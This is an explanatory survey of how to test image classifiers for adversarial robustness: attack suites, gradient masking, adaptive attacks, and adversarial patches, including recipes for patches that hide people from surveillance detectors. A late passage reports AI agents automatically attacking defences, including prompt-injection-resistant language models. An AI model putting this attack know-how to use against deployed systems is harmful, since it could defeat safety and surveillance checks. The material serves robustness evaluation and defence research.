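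On Mądry's network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and the combined result almost matches the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues reached with their tuned attack. The other rows show why one attack isn't enough. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all model, which kept its clean accuracy of 79.28%. That network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes and its gradients are unreliable for finding attacks. Square Attack worked best on this model because it doesn't use gradients.

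### What happened to the published scores

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack, most of them from papers at leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the worst case, an MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero.

The exception scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with a published 52.81%. Its developers had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. Hand-tuned tests could therefore be accurate, but readers had no easy way to tell which ones were.

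The re-test also changed the models' ranking. The two models with the highest published scores on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the score of Mądry's much older method. Some small differences arose because some papers had used only part of the test set or because Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models themselves, but neither is likely to explain a drop of 30 points.

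They also tested randomised defences, which add chance to the model's computation, in nine further experiments. They averaged 20 gradient computations at each APGD step to reduce the noise. Accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine experiments, and by more than 10 points in seven.

### RobustBench and its admission rules

A leaderboard needs the same test to be reliable for every entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore accept only models that meet three conditions:

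- **Useful gradients.** The model's gradients with respect to the image must generally not be zero. A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels can have zero gradients almost everywhere. This stops gradient-based attacks, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- **A deterministic forward pass.** The same image must always produce the same output. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy. It can also change the label from one run to the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
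- **No optimisation loop inside the model.** Some defences solve a separate optimisation problem for each image before classifying it. Backpropagating through that loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules could bias the leaderboard, because randomness can sometimes make a model more robust. They preferred a narrower leaderboard with reliable scores, and they plan to relax the rules if someone finds a standard test that works for the excluded models. Developers must also provide a public paper and the trained weights, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves.

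The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score that AutoAttack or any other valid attack has produced. For most entries, it is within a tenth of a point of the AutoAttack score. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes some larger gaps.

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top version | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with an approximate gradient for the added component |
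| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus APGD images from the model it was built on |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

These corrections change the ranking. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score in the table but ranks second on best known accuracy, behind a model with 73.71% on both measures. The neural ODE model would rank fifth on AutoAttack score but ranks sixteenth on best known accuracy.

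AutoAttack warns the user if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack uses less information than those attacks, so it should not find many errors that they missed, and such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The warning appears for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all models but not for MeanSparse, so its absence doesn't prove that a score is accurate.

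### The same attack in different software

Two teams can get different results from attacks with the same name. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original developers. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

AttackBench combines all the attacks by recording the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. It plots the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget for this combined attack and for each implementation. The closer an implementation's curve is to the combined one, the higher its "optimality", up to 100%. No single implementation reached 100%, which supports using several attacks together.

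| APGD test | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 norm | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, about 26% | One start or five |
| ImageNet, L∞ norm | AdvLib library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR loss or cross-entropy |

(The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) Neither gap comes from a programming error. The ART version used up its allowed passes on five starts before it could try smaller budgets, so it would probably do better with more computation. The ImageNet result is more worrying because the original version has the weaker default loss. A tester who reports only "APGD" doesn't specify the loss, which was the setting that mattered most.

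Cinà and colleagues also found outright mistakes, including attacks that crashed on certain inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, warns against using ready-made attacks without checking the code. One way to check is to run the software on a public RobustBench model and compare the result with the leaderboard. The report should then list the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts.

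### The limits of a fixed suite

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its settings are a compromise between strength and computation. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts on 500 images, the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy fell to 8.0%, compared with 20.44% in the standard run.

AutoAttack also counts every wrong label as a failure. The bank's cheque reader could get a low score mostly because it misreads 7s as 1s under attack, so the bank would still need its own targeted test.

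A more basic limit is that AutoAttack doesn't adapt its method to the defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that pairs each real class with a decoy and counts a prediction of the decoy as a prediction of the real class. AutoAttack mostly pushed images into the harmless decoys and measured the model's robust accuracy at 58.61%, but an attack that also avoided the decoys cut this to 29.52%.

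Developers can also fit a defence to the suite without meaning to. AutoAttack is public, so a team can test fifty variants of a model and publish the one with the highest score. Some of that variant's advantage may come from weaknesses in AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to attack the leaderboard's models with their own methods.

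## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed it. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. A common cause of misses is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples. An attacker who tries random changes, or who computes the attack on a similar model, may still find them easily.

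Models can learn to mask their gradients during training, as some classifiers trained on FGSM images do. Developers can also build masking into a defence, on purpose or by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the built-in kind "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They describe three types and a way to bypass each.

### Three kinds of unusable gradient

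A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step in the model isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Most small changes to a pixel therefore have no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero.

The repair is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real model, including the awkward layer, but uses a smooth stand-in for that layer during backpropagation. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, so the cleaned image g(x) is close to x. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

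gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value x to the nearest tenth, r, and the classifier's margin is 0.9 − 2r. At x = 0.43, r is 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, so the classifier is correct. The true gradient is zero because nearby values such as 0.44 also round to 0.4, so PGD leaves x unchanged. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gets a slope of −2, so the attack raises x. Once x passes 0.45, it rounds to 0.5, the margin drops to −0.1, and the classifier is wrong.

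Each BPDA gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defence.

Random gradients arise when a defence adds randomness to the computation, for instance by resizing each image to a random size. A step that helps against one random draw may not help against the next. The attacker can average the gradient over several draws before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing such defences by fixing the random choice and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, something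 other than randomness is stopping it.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process each image many times before classifying it. The repeated passes act as one extremely deep network, so backpropagation multiplies their derivatives together. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.8 per pass shrinks the gradient to about 0.00000002% of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 makes it about 83 million times larger.

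A change of variables avoids this problem. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence leaves every such image unchanged, and searches over z instead of x. The attacker can then compute the gradient without differentiating through the defence's long computation. For example, if the defence replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, the attacker searches among that model's outputs.

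### Nine defences from one conference

Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defenses within the limits each paper had set. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Developers' accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
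|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | – | 55% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | None found | 46% | 47% |
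| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 16% | 15% |

The rows cover three datasets and several budgets, so they don't rank the defences, but they show how large the errors in the original tests were. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over those choices reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

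Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model. They found adversarial examples among that model's outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them. The real version finds the replacement imperfectly, which disrupts the attack, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

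Thermometer encoding also weakened a good defence, adversarial training. The two combined scored 80% in the developers' test but 30% in the re-test, well below adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

### Six checks

In the thermometer paper's own results, the combined model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another model. A white-box attacker can use transferred images too, so the white-box attack must have missed many of the model's errors.

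Most of the checks in the next table compare the main attack with a weaker or less informed one that it should always at least match. Athalye and colleagues list the first five, and Carlini and colleagues add the last.

| Check | Bad sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Run FGSM and PGD | FGSM succeeds more often | PGD is stuck at a local maximum or has a bad step size |
| Run query and transfer attacks | They find errors that PGD missed | The gradients are hidden or misleading |
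| Remove the perturbation budget | Accuracy stays above zero | The attack doesn't work on this model |
| Try at least 100,000 random changes per image | They find errors that PGD missed | PGD is missing even easy errors |
| Raise the budget | Accuracy rises or hardly falls | The attack isn't using the extra room |
| Plot the loss at each step | The loss doesn't rise | The gradient is useless or the steps are too large |

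If the size of the perturbation is unlimited, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so an attack can always succeed on every image. For random search, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. The tester starts far from the original image and, after each success, samples only at smaller distances.

Testers should compare attacks image by image, because totals can hide a fault in an attack. Suppose PGD fools a model on 60 of 100 images and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fools it on 40. If ten of those 40 are images on which PGD failed, robust accuracy is at most 30%, not the 40% that PGD alone suggests, and testers should look for the fault in PGD's attacks on those ten images.

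Two further tests check the attack itself. The tester can run the attack on the model with the defence removed, since an attack that fails there too is probably broken. A new attack should also succeed against older defences that others have already defeated.

Agreement between attacks is useful only if the attacks are really different. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, checked a small simulated quantum classifier by comparing PGD with random changes and with a method that estimates gradients from queries. They did not count averaging over randomness as a further check, because their simulator was deterministic and the averaged gradients were identical to PGD's.

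Passing every check does not prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass it and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers began to treat the five signs from 2018 as a conclusive test. They warn that the signs don't cover every case of gradient obfuscation, and that defences which add noise to the network often owe their apparent robustness to such obfuscation.

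### Finding the fault in an attack

The six checks can show that an attack is failing without showing why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six automatic indicators, each linked to a particular fault and its fix.

| Indicator | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
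| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model classifies correctly | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
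| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Checking the indicators in this order saves computation. The tester computes the first two on a small sample (ten images in the paper) and fixes any fault before running the full attack. The next three indicators use that attack's results. If these show no problem and the attack still fails, the tester runs it without a perturbation budget on another small sample.

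Silent success was a widespread programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries.

They then re-tested seven defences. Other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations of six were wrong. Pintor and colleagues added the seventh, deep neural rejection, to show that the indicators also work on defences that detect adversarial examples. The third column gives the better result from running APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack, with each of its two losses.

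| Defence | Original test | APGD | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Each figure comes from 100 images, so gaps of a few points mean little. APGD did as well as the repaired attacks on four of the seven defences. It did much worse on the other three, which have erratic gradients or, for JPEG compression, no usable gradient. The choice of loss also mattered. On defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% with the DLR loss.

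None of the indicators triggered on two models that Pintor and colleagues considered properly tested, one undefended and one adversarially trained. But the last indicator triggered on all six further published defences they examined, so they concluded that those evaluations were unreliable too. Later evidence gives that conclusion little support. For two of the six, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and *MMA Training*, the best known score in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench is the same as the AutoAttack score (59.53% and 41.44% respectively). A false alarm seems more likely than that nobody has tried hard enough to break them, since an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within a small perturbation budget.

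### Attacks designed for one defence

BPDA and averaging are general tools, but using them well requires knowing how the defence works. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge. After the developers have finalised the defence, the attacker looks for the part it relies on and designs an attack against that part.

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included a test described as adaptive, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Most were no more robust than a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

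Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not a random selection of published defences. But they reported every defence they selected, so they did not leave out any that they failed to break.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. Many of the developers' tests had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had attacked only part of the system. Tramèr and colleagues usually attacked the complete defence with ordinary gradient steps and put most of their effort into choosing the right loss function.

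A badly chosen loss can make an attack fail even if the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose a two-class model has a detector that rejects any image with a suspicion score above 1. The attacker maximises cross-entropy minus the suspicion score and can reach two images:

| | Cross-entropy | Suspicion score | Original loss | Loss with cross-entropy capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
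| Image B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model mislabels both images, since with two classes any cross-entropy above 0.69 is an error. The original loss is higher for A, which the detector rejects, than for B, which would have succeeded. Capping cross-entropy at 1 removes the reward for extra confidence, so the attack chooses B. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if higher values always mean a stronger attack, which is not true of the original loss here.

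An attacker can also evade many detectors by copying the internal features of a normal image. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph from another class and changes the image being attacked until both produce nearly the same activations in an inner layer of the network. The classifier then tends to give the changed image the photograph's label, and the detector finds little unusual about it.

Several developers also combined their defences with adversarial training and reported higher robustness than either method gave alone. Many of these combinations turned out to be less robust than adversarial training by itself, for the same reason as with thermometer encoding.

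### Three defences on the RobustBench leaderboard

MeanSparse and the stable neural ODE, two entries whose AutoAttack scores later fell, each add a component to a model that was already robust. Comparing each entry with its original model therefore shows whether the component helped.

| Added component | Original model | AutoAttack score with component | Best known accuracy with component |
|---|---|---|---|
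| MeanSparse, top version | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second version | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

(The leaderboard identifies the neural ODE's original model only by a code name, which appears to match the entry with 66.56%.)

Under AutoAttack, the three components appear to improve robustness by 1.6, 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under the stronger attacks, these gains become losses of 0.6, 2.1 and 2.4 points. The exact losses are uncertain because a better attack might also lower the original models' scores, but the results no longer show that the components improve robustness.

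MeanSparse replaces internal features that are close to their average with that average. Small changes to those features then have no effect, so their gradient is zero, as in the rounding example. The attack that produced the lower scores used BPDA to get around the zero gradient.

The neural ODE defence passes features through a block that solves a differential equation. Its score fell when testers added adversarial images computed on the original model. This transfer attack found errors that the white-box attacks had missed, which is the second bad sign in the table of checks. Any tester with access to the original model could have run it.

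k-winners-take-all is an activation function designed to disrupt gradients. With k = 1, each layer keeps only its largest activation, so 5.0 and 4.9 become 5.0 and 0. If the second rises to 5.1, they become 0 and 5.1. The gradient on one side of this jump can't be used to predict the output on the other side.

Extra restarts of Square Attack cut this model's accuracy to 7.40%, from 18.50% under AutoAttack. The model contains no randomness, but averaging the loss over noisy copies of each image still helps because it smooths out the jumps. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 copies per image to get their 9% result, and two indicators still showed that a better attack might exist. According to RobustBench, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut the accuracy of a different k-winners-take-all model to 0.16%.

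### Cleaning the image first

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the model classifies the image. The best-known recent kind adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The process combines randomness with a long chain of computation, so it is very easy to test badly.

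According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues reported in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. Once they corrected both faults, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified each image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. So a tester should run the checks on adversarially trained models too.

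*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two simpler forms of purification, JPEG compression and added noise, against visible perturbations on web-shop pages that an AI agent processes. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with noise. An adaptive attack cut these to 8.3% and 12.1%, using BPDA for the compression and averaging over two random draws per step for the noise. The uncertainty ranges are wide but don't overlap (for JPEG, 28.3% to 51.7% under the first attack and 1.7% to 16.7% under the adaptive one).

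### Can AI agents do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents can now do some of that analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences on their own. A group of agents together broke 87% of the defences written as course exercises but only 37% of those taken from real research code. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many of the real defences (30% against 13%).

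An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark of 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. The agent received the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half the clean level. It had to run the model, make it differentiable, and attack it with FGSM and then PGD, in that order.

| Stage | Real defences completed by Claude Sonnet 3.7, out of 51 |
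|---|---|
| Running the model | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 22 |
| Working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Working PGD attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had made the model differentiable, so it had no gradient to follow. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. These failures are not evidence of how robust the defences are. Obfuscated gradients caused many of the later failures, and the agent never found the right repair when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack. In one case it wrote its own gradient for an awkward layer, but that gradient was just the sum of the pixel values and gave no useful direction.

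These results are from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably do better. The best recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents based on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 improved on more than 30 published attack algorithms. Their best algorithm succeeded in every test against a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads), while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting parts of existing attacks, which fits the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that breaking a defence rarely requires a new technique.

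*Claudini* proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. They are cheap enough for that, since an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the early version of AutoAdvExBench. The tester can confirm any adversarial example the agent finds by running the image through the model, but if the agent finds none, the tester still has to work out whether the defence is robust or the agent got stuck.

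## Building and testing adversarial patches

FGSM and PGD spread small changes over the whole image. An adversarial patch instead replaces one region and leaves every other pixel unchanged. The attacker can choose any pixel values within that region. People will usually notice the patch, but they will still recognise the rest of the image, so the correct label stays the same.

### Why an attack can be visible

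*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) dropped the requirement that a change to an image be invisible. Many systems process images without a person checking each one, and someone who does notice an odd sticker may take it for art. The pen marks a fraudster adds to a cheque don't have to be invisible either.

Brown and colleagues argued that defences against small changes may not stop large changes confined to one area. A 50 × 50 patch covers 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph. It can change 7,500 colour values, each by up to 1 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the largest possible L2 change is about 87. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value allows an L2 change of at most about 6.1 across the whole image.

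Later results support this argument, with one qualification. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used patches made of scattered pieces to attack two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training using PGD at 8/255.

| Share of the image covered | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.8% | 70.7% |
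| 3% | 0.6% | 57.3% |
| 6% | 0.7% | 31.4% |
| 12% | 0.1% | 13.0% |

Training against small changes helped a great deal against the smallest patches, but the benefit shrank as the patches grew. A tester therefore can't infer resistance to patches from an L∞ score.

### The patch operator

Brown and colleagues describe the attack with an operator A(p, x, l, t). It takes a patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result onto the image x at location l. In symbols,

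A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − μ) · x + μ · t(p),

where t(p) is the transformed patch, already moved to location l. The mask μ is 1 for pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication works pixel by pixel. If an image value is 0.8 and the patch value above it is 0.1, the result is 0.1. Outside the mask, the 0.8 stays as it is.

The mask replaces PGD's perturbation budget as the limit on the attacker:

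| | PGD with an L∞ budget | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels the attacker can change | All of them | Only those under the mask |
| Largest change to one value | ε | The full range, from 0 to 1 |
| Projection after each step | Cut the change back to ±ε | Cut the patch values back to 0 or 1 |
| Usual measure of strength | ε | Share of the image covered |

An attacker can also combine the two limits. To disguise a patch as a harmless picture, Brown and colleagues kept every patch value within ε of that picture. In a related test, patches made to resemble a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of their effect.

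### Expectation over transformation

PGD normally computes a new perturbation for each image. Brown and colleagues wanted one patch that would work on any image, in any position and at a range of sizes and angles. They therefore looked for the patch that maximises an average:

max over p of the average of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)), taken over images x, locations l and transformations t.

This is a version of expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the viewpoint or lighting changes. Attacks on randomised defences use the same averaging, but here the randomness represents the conditions under which a camera might capture the patch.

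The logarithm discourages patches that work brilliantly in most positions and fail in others. Suppose a tester compares two patches in three positions:

| | Target probability in each position | Average probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.66 | −1.54 |
| Patch B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Patch A has the higher average probability, but the objective prefers patch B, which produces the target label in all three positions.

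Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attack estimates its gradient from random samples. Rotating, resizing and moving a patch are differentiable. For example, if the attack shrinks a patch to half its width by averaging blocks of four pixels, each pixel in a block receives a quarter of the gradient at the resulting pixel.

One optimisation loop works as follows:

1. Fill the patch with random values.
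2. Draw a batch of training images that don't show the target class.
3. Choose a random location, angle and size for each image, and paste the patch on.
4. Run the patched images through the model and compute the loss for the target class.
5. Backpropagate to the patch, leaving the images and the model's weights unchanged.
6. Add up the gradients from the whole batch and move the patch values in the direction that lowers the loss.
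7. Cut any value below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.
8. Repeat from line 2 for a set number of rounds.

The tester then measures the patch's success on new images and new random placements, because a patch can overfit its training images.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the averaging on perturbations that cover the whole image. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random target class for each, and checked every altered image under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, shift, resizing, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of these views and the correct label in 0.9%. Without the attack, it labelled 70.0% of such views correctly.

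An adversarial example that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller change than one that must also survive shifting and resizing, so the tester should base the range of transformations on the threat model. A patch built for too narrow a range may fail in use, while too wide a range may lead the tester to underestimate an attacker who controls the camera angle.

### The toaster experiment

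Brown and colleagues tested patches for the target class "toaster" on five ImageNet classifiers, under four conditions:

| Condition | Models used to compute the patch | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|
| White-box ensemble | All five | The same five, averaged |
| White-box single model | One | The same one |
| Black-box | Four | The fifth |
| Control | None (a picture of a real toaster) | – |

Each patch size was tested by pasting the patch at random locations on 400 randomly chosen test images. With that many images, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

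The computed patches were far more effective than the toaster picture at the same size. This control matters because a classifier can legitimately answer "toaster" when an image contains a picture of one. Brown and colleagues believe that a patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to report the most prominent object. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

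In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017), the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

How large a patch must be depends on what the attacker needs it to do. Brown and colleagues needed a fairly large patch to reliably produce a chosen label on an unseen model, for any image and in any position. They contrast this with an earlier white-box attack that fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, or 0.1% of the picture. That attack accepted any wrong label and computed a new change for each image. In tests by He and colleagues, an existing attack that also computes a separate patch for each image reduced an ImageNet model's accuracy to 6.2% when the patch covered 3%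 of the image, to 1.2% at 6% coverage, and to zero at 12%.

A patch's success rate should be reported with the area covered, the target rule, the number of images the patch had to work on, and who chose the location. Suppose a patch succeeds in 30% of random placements. If ten placements on the same image were independent, an attacker who could try all ten would succeed at least once on 97% of images. Real placements aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but an average over random placements can still hide a serious weakness.

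### Hiding objects from detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make a detector report an extra toaster without changing its other detections. Later attacks aimed to stop the detector from reporting the other objects. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can sit anywhere in the image and make a detector miss everything. It cut the YOLO detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

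Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed patches that hide people from YOLOv2, a detector that divides an image into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell. Each box has an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object) and a score for each class. A 416 × 416 image gives a 13 × 13 grid and 845 boxes, and the person stays hidden only if no box detects them.

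The loss therefore no longer rewards a target label. The attack minimises

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj,

where L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce and L_tv penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, while α and β set how much these two terms count.

The maximum in L_obj matters because a single high-scoring box is enough to reveal a person. Suppose three boxes cover a person, with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0, and the alarm threshold is 0.4. The average score is only 0.3, but the first box still triggers the alarm. Minimising the maximum focuses the attack on whichever box is currently most likely to reveal the person.

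Thys and colleagues compared this loss with two others, one using the "person" score and one using the product of both scores. They pasted the patches onto photographs of pedestrians and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product of both scores | 39.31% |
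| Minimises the objectness score | 26.46% |

Recall on the clean photographs is 100% by definition, because Thys and colleagues treated the detector's own detections on those photographs as the correct answers. The noise patch lowered recall by about 13 points just by covering part of each person. The best patch lowered it by about 74 points, so about 61 of those points came from its pattern.

Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector report a different object instead, and one patch that lowered both that score and the objectness score looked like a teddy bear. Thys and colleagues report that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. A patch's failure on a new detector is therefore weak evidence of how that detector would do against a patch computed for it.

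Attackers can build patches without access to the model's gradients. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses only the detector's scores and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. The paper reports a suppression rate of 77.5% with patches covering a median of 8.3% of the image. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) list patch attacks on models that estimate depth, track motion, divide images into regions or count crowds. Testers mainly need to change the loss function when they move from one task to another.

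### ImageNet-Patch as a quick screen

Creating a patch takes far more computation than testing one. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) therefore published ten ready-made patches, each for a different target class, in *ImageNet-Patch*. They optimised each 50 × 50 pixel patch on 20 images and three older networks for 5,000 rounds, or about 300,000 gradient computations per patch. They then pasted every patch onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs with random rotations and shifts. A tester only has to run the resulting 50,000 images through a model, without computing any gradients.

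Pintor and colleagues tested the images on 127 models, six of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the share of patched images that the model classified as the patch's target label.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
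| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

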